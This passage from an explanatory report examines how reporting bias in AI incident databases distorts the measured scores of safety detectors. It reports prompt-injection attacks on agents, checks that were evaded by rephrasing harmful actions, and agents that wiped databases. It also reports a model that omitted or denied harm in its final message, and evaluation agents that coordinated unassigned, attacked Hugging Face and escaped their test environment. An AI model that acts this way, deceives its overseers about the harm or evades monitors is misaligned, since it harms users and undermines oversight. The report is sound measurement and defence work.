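### What a third list adds

Two lists provide three counts (events on list 1 only, on list 2 only and on both), and the tester uses all three to estimate N, p₁ and p₂. No count is left to check whether the lists are independent, but a third list makes that check possible.

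Suppose the third list in the example also records 90% of well-covered events and 30% of the others. List 1 contains 378 (84%) of the 450 events on both list 2 and list 3, but only 72 (48%) of the 150 events that are on list 3 and not on list 2. These percentages would be about the same if the lists were independent and all events were equally likely to be recorded. The tester can therefore see that the lists tend to miss the same events and that the estimate of 800 is probably too low.

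The third list doesn't show how much to add. The answer depends on what the tester assumes about the events that are on no list:

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| All three lists are independent | About 850 |
| Any two lists may be related, but the strength of the relation does not depend on the third | About 1,310 |
| True number | 1,000 |

The model that allows pairs of lists to be related fits the observed counts perfectly, and the model that assumes independence fits them badly, but the better-fitting model gives an estimate further from the truth. No combination of lists can reveal events that had no chance of appearing on any of them, because another 500 such events would leave every count in the example unchanged.

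A third list is more useful if its compilers search different sources than the first two lists used. With three similar lists, 828 of the 1,000 events appear at least once. If the third list instead records 30% of the well-covered events and 90% of the others, 972 appear, so the number of unlisted events, which the tester must estimate, falls from 172 to 28.

Razakason and colleagues describe a study by Davenport and Ball that compared how newspapers, human rights organisations and interviews with witnesses covered state violence in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995. Newspapers concentrated on cities, and human rights organisations emphasised events with many victims. The interviews mostly covered rural areas, where the newspapers missed the most violence.

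### Records that arrive late

Some events are missing from a database only because they haven't been added yet. Razakason and colleagues measured this delay in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest that adds new events every week. They downloaded it every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each event in Africa first appeared. They needed their own copies because the date stamp on an ACLED record changes whenever someone edits the record.

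The copy from 30 June contained 445 events for the week beginning 17 June. By December, the count for that week had risen to 870. An analyst who took the first count as complete would have missed almost half the events eventually recorded, and might have reported a sudden fall in violence.

The researchers modelled the delay with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For each week after an event, they estimated the probability h that the event enters the database, given that it has not done so already. The share of events recorded by week t is then:

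1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If h were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first three weeks, 66% of events would have a record by the end of the third.

Events with more deaths generally appeared in the database sooner. In a given week, an event not yet in the database was about 19% more likely to enter it in a democracy than in a closed autocracy, and about 19% less likely in an electoral autocracy, which holds elections without full political freedom. Protests appeared quickly. Battles also seemed to appear quickly in the raw data, but they were among the slowest events once the model controlled for differences between countries.

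A detector that does best on deadly attacks would therefore probably have higher measured recall one week after the events than several months later.

Epidemiologists correct for late records by nowcasting, which means dividing the current count by the share of events normally recorded by that point. In the June example that share was 445/870, or 51%, so a count of 500 at the same stage would suggest a final total of about 980. Razakason and colleagues do not make this correction, and their results show that the same share would not work for every country. In Sudan, most types of event were most likely to enter the database in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon the likelihood peaked around week 13.

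Nowcasting also estimates only how many events will eventually be recorded, because events that nobody ever reports do not affect the measured delays. The findings on censorship may reflect this gap. Records appeared later where journalists censored themselves less, and the researchers suggest that heavy self-censorship may keep some events from being recorded at all instead of delaying their records.

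On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, all more than 40 weeks old. The researchers removed this and similar large batches of old records because they were studying ordinary weekly updates. Removing them makes sense for a model of delay, but it leaves out some of the best evidence of how much ordinary reporting had missed.

### Requirements and weaknesses of each method

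| Method | What the tester needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Field crews | Observers who choose events without using the database and do not add to it | Crews choose events that people are also more likely to report |
| Telephone survey | Residents near possible events, and neutral questions | Nobody lives there, or people remember times or sizes wrongly |
| Photographs | Images that show an object of known size | People photograph unusual cases, and almost nobody records the absence of an event |
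| Search for documents about measured events | Measurements that cover all places and that the detector does not use | The measurements and the records define events differently, or the search misses documents |
| Source with different motives | Records from people who learn of events in another way | The second source has similar gaps, or one source influences the other |
| Two overlapping lists | Reliable matching, independent lists and equal reporting probabilities within each group | Shared blind spots make the total too small; missed matches make it too large |
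| Three or more lists | The same matching, and an assumption about events on no list | Several assumptions are plausible and give different totals, or some events cannot appear on any list |
| Repeated snapshots | Regular copies of the database and a stable pattern of delay | The pattern changes, old records arrive in batches, or events never get a record |

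## Whether AI incident databases show the same patterns

Most of these methods need events that someone found without using the database, and researchers who study AI incidents seldom have such a sample. They often argue by analogy with other fields instead. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, name six biases in AI incident databases: visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, appeal to the media, geography and language, and whether victims can make themselves heard. They don't estimate how large any of these biases is. Testers need those sizes to weight records, so they need to know which biases researchers have actually measured for AI.

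### A few people supply most of the records

By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, up from 962 in March 2025. An unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent 934 of its 5,866 submissions. The 123 named contributors had sent the other 4,932, an average of 40 each, but the number per contributor varied widely. In the March 2025 data, Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent a single report, a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former AIID editors.

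Measurements show that a small group supplies most of the AIID's records. An editor who changes habits can affect the AIID's records for the whole world, whereas a US forecast office that does so affects the storm records only for its own area.

Having few contributors would hardly bias the database if they read widely and submitted every failure they came across. Someone could test whether contributors' interests affect the mix of incidents by drawing a random sample of news stories about AI failures and checking which ones reached the database. Neither of these studies did this, so the effect is plausible but unconfirmed.

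There is some evidence that the number of reports in a database depends on how they are collected. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project on the AIID's blog, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022. They attribute the dip to a limitation in data collection rather than to fewer incidents, but don't explain the limitation. Reports then rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

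An analyst who compared the two years would struggle to separate the recovery in collection from the growth in chatbot use. The Oklahoma City forecast office searched only the counties it had warned, so Hales could compare them with the unwarned counties. The AIID has no similar comparison group for 2022.

### Countries, languages and newspapers

The AIID and AIM both start from news reports, so differences in what newspapers cover can carry over into the databases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured some of these differences in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 36,793 negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories.

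The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that covered four of the categories. One article can count in several.

| Risk | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa | UK | US | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 | 36.8 | 37.3 | 1.8 |
| Malicious use | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 1.2 |
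| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 1.7 |
| Misinformation | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 1.4 |

The ratios are much smaller than the 10- to 100-fold differences in hail reports between neighbouring US counties, but the two are not comparable. Hales counted reports per square mile, whereas these figures describe the mix of topics within each country's press and include warnings about possible future harm. If South Africa suffers more economic harm from AI than Israel does, its press coverage may simply reflect that. The figures therefore show that coverage differs between countries, but not how likely a given incident is to be reported in each.

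Coverage differs between US outlets about as much as it does between countries. Outlets that a media-rating website classed as right-biased covered socioeconomic harm in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 40.2% at right-centre outlets. Right-biased outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% at left-biased outlets.

Right-biased and left-biased outlets can also cover different stories within the same category, such as discrimination. Right-biased outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots that they considered unfair to conservatives. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Contributors who read only right-biased outlets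 would probably send the AIID different discrimination incidents from contributors who read only left-biased ones.

The sample leans towards the United States, which supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles. Most of the search terms came from *New York Times* articles and the rest from articles in the AIID, so the search favoured stories that use similar words. Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected.

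The same three researchers cover 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They found that the press gave the most attention to societal risks and the least to environmental ones. This sample is also entirely in English, so it can't show how many harms are reported only in other languages.

Neither database is entirely limited to English. Some AIID contributors use translation tools, and AIM has an entry about Meta collecting children's data that rests on articles in Greek. Still, Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news tend to over-represent dramatic events reported in English, though they don't estimate how many incidents in other languages are missing. Temperature records can show extreme heat in Africa that EM-DAT has no entry for, but there is no comparable measurement that would show a biased hiring system in Turkey or Brazil.

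### What companies tell their investors

Regulatory filings by companies that make or use AI could provide a check on press reports. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal action if they mislead investors, so their filings have a different purpose from news stories.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks companies named in their filings. They merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016 and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as privacy, security weaknesses and disinformation. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before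 and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had named that type of risk.

| | Company named the risk type afterwards | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had named it before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Had not named it before | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

The filings therefore left out the risk type of half the incidents altogether. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

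In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual filings before or after the accident. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support chatbot to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Three months earlier, Meta had warned investors of security weaknesses in its AI. It changed the wording in its next filing but added nothing about this type of risk.

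The 50% match rate overstates how well the filings cover incidents, because a filing only has to mention the same type of risk to count as a match. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as a match for a case in which its Bing chatbot made things up. The share of incidents that filings missed fell to 42% when the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and was still 26% when they accepted any mention of harm from AI.

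Filings missed some types of incident much more often than others. They missed 33% of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media or the concentration of power. One of these harms came from a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

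A company that names many risks will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Companies had actually named the risk in advance for 62% of system failures and 1% of harms to society, compared with 54% and 29% in the shuffled data.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings mainly when it could cost them money. The driver of a crashed car can sue, but nobody can easily claim compensation for a less informed public. Disaster records show a similar gap between floods and heatwaves, where harm spread thinly over many people is harder to attribute to a cause. However, the researchers did not observe what each incident cost. An omission doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because a harm can be serious for its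 victims and still too small to matter to investors.

The share of incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies seem to have been responding to general interest in AI, so the drop may not reflect better reporting of incidents. The proportion of companies that named any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of companies' first mentions of a risk type came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

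The study starts with incidents from the databases and looks for them in the filings, so the 50% measures gaps in the filings. To measure how complete the databases are, a tester would need to start with incidents that companies had disclosed and look for them in the databases. That sample would probably be small, because companies rarely describe individual incidents.

The matching shows how much the choice of channel changes the mix of incident types. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones, largely because many reports of malicious use name no company. Failures and limitations of AI systems rise from 13% to 30%. A detector that catches 50% of malicious use, 90% of system failures and 70% of everything else would have a recall of 0.64 on the full list and 0.74 on the matched part, even though both come from the same databases.

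### Large companies

Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI does not file with the SEC, but it is linked to more incidents on the full list than any company except Alphabet.

Allmendinger and colleagues state that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Their figures show that a few companies dominate the records, but they don't show that the press is more likely to report a failure at Alphabet than the same failure at a small firm. Alphabet has far more users than most companies, so it would probably have more recorded incidents even if every company's failures were equally likely to be reported.

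Hales had a similar problem with cities but could compare neighbouring counties, where the climate was almost the same. An equivalent test for AI would need two companies whose products fail equally often. Researchers could look for companies of different sizes that run the same model for the same purpose, and divide each company's recorded incidents by its number of users.

### Entries that are not separate incidents

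As the first section described, AIM can split one incident into several entries when articles appear more than four days apart. Its 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 described only three cases, and its eight entries in 2024 described one. Entries therefore rose almost tenfold between the two years, while cases tripled.

Duplication rose from eight entries per case in the first year to about 26 in the second, so it does not cancel out in a comparison between years. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but continuing news coverage is a likely reason for the increase. Court cases and follow-up articles can keep a death in the news for months, and with a four-day window, each new burst of coverage can become another entry. Duplicates in AIM may therefore be most common for the incidents that attract the most attention.

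The AIID has fewer duplicates because people edit it, but its 12 matching entries for 2025 were not all individual cases either. Six described people who had harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts, and three were articles about general patterns. The other three reported tests in which someone had deliberately prompted a chatbot to give harmful replies. A tester who replayed all 12 against a content filter would mix vulnerable users' conversations with prompts written by researchers.

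By mid-2026 AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues removed stories in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, then merged reports of the same event. This left 6,129 incidents that appeared only in AIM. Many of the other entries were hazards, duplicates or incidents already in the AIID or AIAAIC.

To find duplicates, they grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate in unclear cases, because they preferred leaving a duplicate to deleting an incident by mistake, so the merged list probably still contains some duplicates. A tester who cares more about weighting incidents equally than about including all of them might choose to merge records in unclear cases.

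### Records that arrive months later

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the record date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where both dates are known. The gap was at most 5 days for a quarter of these incidents and at least 485 days (about 16 months) for another quarter.

Delays this long can make the count for a recent year much too low. If incidents began at an even rate during a year, and delays were spread evenly between these points, only about half of the year's incidents would be recorded by 31 December. ACLED's first count for a week of conflict in Africa was also about half of its later count, but that gap closed within months.

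The 117 days include more than reporting delay. The start date marks when the harm began, and some harms, such as those from a biased algorithm, continue for years before anyone notices. The record date is the date under which a database lists the incident, which may be earlier than the day someone added it.

The figure is also too low because the researchers could measure the gap only for incidents that already had records. An incident that began in early 2026 and becomes known in 2028 is missing from their data, so long delays are under-represented among recent incidents. Razakason and colleagues avoided much of this problem by saving a copy of ACLED every week. Someone could do the same with the AIID and AIM.

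Analysts also introduce errors when they fill in vague dates. Allmendinger and colleagues place an incident known only by its year on 1 January, which inflates the count for the first quarter. The cluster of wind reports at exactly 50 knots is similar, in that a default value looks like a real pattern. A tester who matched a detector's alarms to incidents by date would have to exclude these entries.

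### Changes in press attention

There is only weak evidence that journalists cover AI failures less as the failures become routine, though one might expect this because journalists favour what is new. If they do, the number of records could fall while the harm stayed the same, and a new safeguard would appear to work.

Chen and colleagues found that coverage of incidents with robots fell considerably after 2018, while coverage of self-driving cars grew rapidly. Robot accidents had affected relatively few people, and journalists were turning to systems with broader effects, such as predictive policing. But total coverage grew as more organisations adopted AI, whereas the argument about routine predicts that it would fall. Coverage of robots may also have fallen because there were fewer accidents. Chen and colleagues grouped reports by topic and did not estimate how many incidents went unreported.

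The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted AIM's news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell. A shrinking share does not necessarily mean fewer stories. For example, if a theme went from 100 of 1,000 stories to 200 of 4,000, its coverage would double but its share would fall from 10% to 5%.

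To test whether news coverage declines over time, a researcher would need a count of incidents that does not depend on news reports. Compulsory reports of self-driving car crashes could provide one. If the share of officially reported crashes that also appear in the AIID fell each year, after allowing for severity, journalists would be losing interest. A fall in the number of AIID entries could not show this by itself.

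### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues tried to rely less on the press by searching 17 channels for failures of AI agents. These included security advisories, company announcements, academic demonstrations and court records as well as news. They found 602 candidates and removed 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source to support them.

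The additional channels did not remove the dependence on a few sources. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. The ten largest sites together supplied 170, or about half. These records depend less on press coverage than the AIID does and more on what interests a few security researchers.

This concentration also makes the figures less certain than they seem. Of the 336 records, 24% described real harm. If every record were independent, the 95% interval would be 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues treated records from the same website as a block, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. Testers who replay cases from the registry should expect a similar loss of precision, because records from the same website may well describe similar attacks.

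Requiring agents to get a person's approval may help prevent harm, but comparing harm rates in the registry can't show whether it does. Real harm occurred in 54% of records about fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those about agents that need approval, but the records for the two groups reached the public by different routes. Real harm is common in records that came from attacks in actual use or from failures without an attacker. The registry has 33 such records for fully autonomous agents and only two for agents that need approval.

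The registry leaves out deepfakes and models that score people for eligibility, so the biased credit-scoring model from the funnel example would be missing from it by definition.

### What could take the place of radar

Radar can suggest that hail fell where nobody reported any. The closest equivalent for AI is a company's log of what its systems wrote and did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, reports that three providers of large models account for more than 80% of deployments. The logs of a few companies could therefore cover most use.

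Outside researchers rarely see chatbot logs. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, but nobody outside the company can check this figure. Logs also show what a chatbot replied but not what the user did afterwards. Radar has a similar limitation, because it measures hail in the air and some of that hail melts before reaching the ground. Meteorologists can send a crew to measure the hail that lands, but researchers can't easily find out what a user did after a conversation.

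Insurance claims could be another source of incident data. A company that fears a lawsuit has reason to keep quiet about a failure, but it has to tell its insurer if it wants compensation. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database from public incidents and their customers' private data.

A database of insurance claims would currently miss many AI incidents. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under cyber or general liability policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer may pay a claim without recording that an agent caused the loss. Some insurers have also started to exclude AI from their policies, and customers have little reason to report losses that aren't covered. A person harmed by a chatbot would appear only if the harm led to a claim against a policyholder.

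### What counts as one event

AI incidents have no standard unit comparable to the inch used to measure hail. The official threshold for severe hail changed in 2010 and is now one inch. People misjudge hail sizes, but they agree on the length of an inch. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuing episode and any lawsuits that follow as one incident. Kumar and colleagues count a whole campaign of attacks as one record, but they may count a security weakness and a later attack that exploits it separately.

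Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm in the United States shows how much the choice matters. Each row of the table is a possible estimate of how common the harm was.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 |
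| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Harms that a language model estimated from AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |

All the counts rose, with increases ranging from 70% to several thousandfold. Some of these differences come from duplicates and errors, which better editing would reduce. Editing would not remove the difference between counting deaths and counting conversations that went badly, because these are different events. Before scoring a filter, a tester has to decide whether it should catch individual replies, dangerous conversations or users in danger.

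### How much people use AI

A meteorologist can compare hail reports from two counties by dividing each count by the county's area. Comparing AI incident counts requires a measure of exposure, such as how much each system is used, and companies seldom publish one.

Surveys give only a rough measure of exposure. In one that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. They estimate that conversations about self-harm tripled. The survey covered a different use and counted people instead of conversations, so it does not contradict their estimate. Individual cases in the AIID also tripled, so cases per unit of exposure stayed the same if exposure tripled, as in their estimate, but rose by half if it only doubled, as in the survey.

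A denominator is even harder to find for deliberate attacks. Criminals don't disclose how many scam calls they make with cloned voices, and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues lacked the data to classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people criminals had targeted.

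Trout and colleagues plot the ratio of incidents to usage for the most capable AI models. This ratio is more informative than a raw count, but it still rises when journalists cover AI more closely.

### What the overlap between AI databases could reveal

The AIID and AIM are incomplete lists of similar events, so they seem suitable for capture–recapture. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the AIID had six individual cases and AIM had three. Mengesha and colleagues describe the results as similar but not identical, without saying how many cases appear in both. The estimated total would be six if all three of AIM's cases were also in the AIID, nine if two were, and 18 if only one was.

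Both databases depend on the press, so they probably miss many of the same cases, which would make the estimate too low. At best, it would cover only cases that had some chance of becoming news, which excludes nearly all of the estimated 4 million conversations with an undesired reply.

The merged list of Allmendinger and colleagues is large enough for a more stable estimate, but the published totals do not show how many incidents AIM shares with the AIID or AIAAIC. Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,872 were in the AIID or AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were only in AIM. The estimated total would be about 20,500 if 1,000 of the 2,872 were also in AIM, and about 11,700 if 2,000 were.

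Even if the exact overlap were known, shared news sources would lower the estimate, while matches missed under the cautious merging rule would raise it. Splitting the incidents by type and country would reduce the error from shared sources, but only if coverage was roughly even within each group.

Kumar and colleagues decided not to use the duplicates from their 17 channels for a similar estimate of how many events remained undisclosed, because the channels overlap and nobody had sampled them at random.

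## What reporting bias does to tests of AI safety detectors

For most AI harms, nobody knows how likely people are to report a case or can calculate exactly how far reporting bias has shifted a detector's score. But researchers have published enough detail about a few tests to show which scores depend on the choice of cases. Some researchers have also checked their records against better sources, or used official records instead of press reports.

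### Replaying published conversations

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AIID, social media and news sites for *RealHarm* (2025). They kept an incident only if it was a conversation between a person and a text-based AI system, all or much of its exact wording was public, and the AI's failure could harm the company running the system, for example by damaging its reputation. This left 68 unsafe conversations. GPT-4o drafted a safe version of each by changing only the AI's replies, and the researchers edited the drafts.

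They ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on all 136 conversations. The table shows some of the results. The systems date from early 2025, so the figures are not a guide to current products. The last column is recalculated from the published counts.

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | Recall | "FPR" as published | False positive rate |
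|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMGuard | 52 | 35 | 76% | 40% | 51% |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 | 56% | 46% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 | 35% | 33% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 | 88% | 5% | 4% |

The paper's "FPR" column divides false alarms by all alarms, which is one minus precision. LLMGuard raised 87 alarms, 35 of them false, so the column shows 40%. But it flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, so its false positive rate was 51%. Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma have the same published figure, although Granite Guardian flagged five more safe conversations than ShieldGemma.

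Precision in this test also depends on the share of unsafe conversations, which the researchers set at half. If one conversation in a hundred were unsafe and the detectors' detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, Azure's precision would fall from 97% to 25% and LLMGuard's from 60% to 1.5%.

### How the choice of conversations affects each score

A harm must pass the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe before it can enter a public database. RealHarm adds another by requiring the text of the conversation. People probably share a chatbot's reply more readily when it is short and shocking. If such replies are also easier to detect, measured recall is too high because they are overrepresented in the database.

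Measured recall could also be too low if a chatbot already used one of the tested filters, because people can report only the replies that the filter missed. Le Jeune and colleagues included chatbots with safety filters, but the dataset has no field for the filter each one used. A tester therefore can't remove those cases or tell from the dataset alone whether measured recall is too high or too low.

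The researchers gave the general-purpose models RealHarm's own list of ten hazards, such as misinformation and brand-damaging conduct. This list showed what the test counted as harmful, which may also explain part of the models' lead over the moderation systems. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter without a source of facts can hardly recognise.

Under-reporting of harms does not directly change the false positive rate, because the researchers wrote the safe conversations themselves. However, each safe conversation keeps the user's original messages, many of them provocative, so ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer false alarms. The scoring rules, in contrast, tend to lower the measured rate for systems that judge one message at a time. For these systems, the researchers checked both sides of the unsafe conversations but only the AI's side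 of the safe ones, so an alarm about a user's message could count as a hit in the unsafe version but not as a false alarm in the safe version.

Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that RealHarm is missing failures that companies kept private, and that this probably helps explain why reputational damage was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents. They warn that RealHarm "should not be treated as a quantitative benchmark". Even without selection bias, 68 cases are too few to rank systems that score similarly. The 95% interval for Azure's recall runs from 37% to 60%, which includes Lakera's 56%.

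The larger results are still informative. OpenAI's filter missed 60 documented failures, and adding the missing data could not reduce that number. LLMGuard flagged about half of the safe conversations. Even if it flagged a far smaller share of ordinary conversations, the false alarms would be a serious drawback in most products.

### Demonstrated attacks and actual harms

Selection makes a much larger difference for detectors that protect AI agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that finds reports of agent failures, checks them and rebuilds the failures as tests. It collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

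AI agents compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 records as written and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. They could not confirm seven, and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two came from a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

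Wang and colleagues had 199 incidents left after excluding cases that were unverified, did not result from an agent's own decision, or would require training a model. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of them as attacks on real products, and 72 had caused harm in actual use. The rest came from companies' own evaluations and reports on attack campaigns.

Many companies test agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a webpage. Suppose a detector catches every prompt injection and nothing else. Its recall would depend almost entirely on where the test cases came from:

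| Source of the test cases | Incidents | Prompt injections | Recall of a perfect injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated by researchers | 89 | 76 | 85% |
| Harm in actual use | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| All eligible incidents | 199 | 82 | 41% |

The 41% recall depends on how many cases the catalogue contains from each source. If researchers published another 89 demonstrations with the same mix, recall would rise to 55%, although neither the detector nor the harm in actual use had changed.

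The 3% estimate is also biased. Owners will notice if their database disappears but may never find out that an attacker has copied their data. Data loss accounts for 32 of the 72 actual harms and data disclosure for only 10. Successful prompt injections may therefore be under-reported, though reporting would have to be extremely uneven to account for the whole gap between 3% and 85%.

In another catalogue, Wang and colleagues kept 199 incidents, of which 90 (45%) involved no attacker. The same was true of 92 of the 487 records (19%) in the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled. Selection rules probably explain part of the difference. For example, Wang and colleagues excluded attacks on research prototypes and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. A detector that looks only for attackers could score very differently on the two catalogues, even though both describe failures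 of AI agents.

The mix of attacks and accidents also changes over time. Attackers were involved in 50 of the 63 eligible incidents in 2025 but 59 of the 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have caused more accidents, or people may have started to report accidents more often. Either way, a developer who tested the same attack detector on each year's incidents could see its recall fall even though the detector had not become worse.

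### Rebuilding an incident

A report often says what an agent did without establishing why. Wang and colleagues treat the explanation in the report as a claim that they can test. They build an offline environment that contains the blamed hazard, and a matched control that is the same except that it lacks the hazard. They run an agent several times in each and estimate:

effect of the hazard = probability of harm with it − probability of harm without it

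In the Replit case mentioned earlier, the reported cause was a database shared by development work and the live site. Running the project's tests wipes the live records in the rebuilt version, while the same tests use a temporary database in the control. A program then checks the files and records for harm.

Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards cause harm in the rebuilt environments, though in 7 of the 108 rebuilt cases the hazard was not the only difference between the two sets of runs.

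Rebuilding an incident fixes some defects in incident records. It can expose a wrong explanation, and it produces a full record of the agent's actions, which press reports almost never include. It also avoids relying on the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. The control provides a harmless case that closely resembles the harmful one. A monitor that raises an alarm in both versions is probably reacting to the task rather than the danger.

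But a rebuilt case is still partly a guess. At least one current model reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 cases (53%). Wang and colleagues report 89% because they also count cases that only older or weaker models reproduced, or that worked only after they adjusted the environment. Eleven cases needed a product detail missing from the incident report, such as whether the interface automatically loads images. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rate of harm was about the same, but the two versions agreed on only 6 of the 11.

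Some incidents are too large to recreate fully. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues recreated the coordination with 70 agents, 35 of which could not finish their task. Eleven of those 35 asked for help on an unassigned board. The researchers could not recreate the escape from the test environment because it depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure. Tests of a monitor on this version would therefore omit the most harmful step.

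Rebuilding incidents also cannot recover those that nobody reported. Wang and colleagues chose one or two incidents from most classes and then added others, so the rebuilt set does not have the same mix as the catalogue. Attackers appear in 60 of the 108 rebuilt cases but in only 10 of the 72 actual harms. A detector's overall recall on this set would therefore reflect which incidents the researchers selected.

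A safeguard can also look more effective than it is when the safeguard and the test come from the same report. Wang and colleagues tried checks such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits, many of them copied from the original reports or from the company's fix. With these checks, the five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the check, the rate rose to between 10% and 43%. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but ignored a spreadsheet attachment containing them. The altered attacks were deliberately difficult and covered fewer cases, so testing on familiar incidents doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the increase shows that a high score on known incidents may reveal little about slightly different ones.

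### Harms to children that build up slowly

Reconstructions of AI agent failures usually contain a clear harmful action, but some harms have no single moment at which a detector should raise an alarm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 (less than 4%) from the AIID.

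Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, about a third. Another 409 involve psychological harm, such as compulsive use or self-harm. Jiao and colleagues warn that these counts come from public reports and do not measure how often children suffer each harm. They expect sudden, legally actionable and newsworthy events to be more likely to be reported than private harms that develop slowly.

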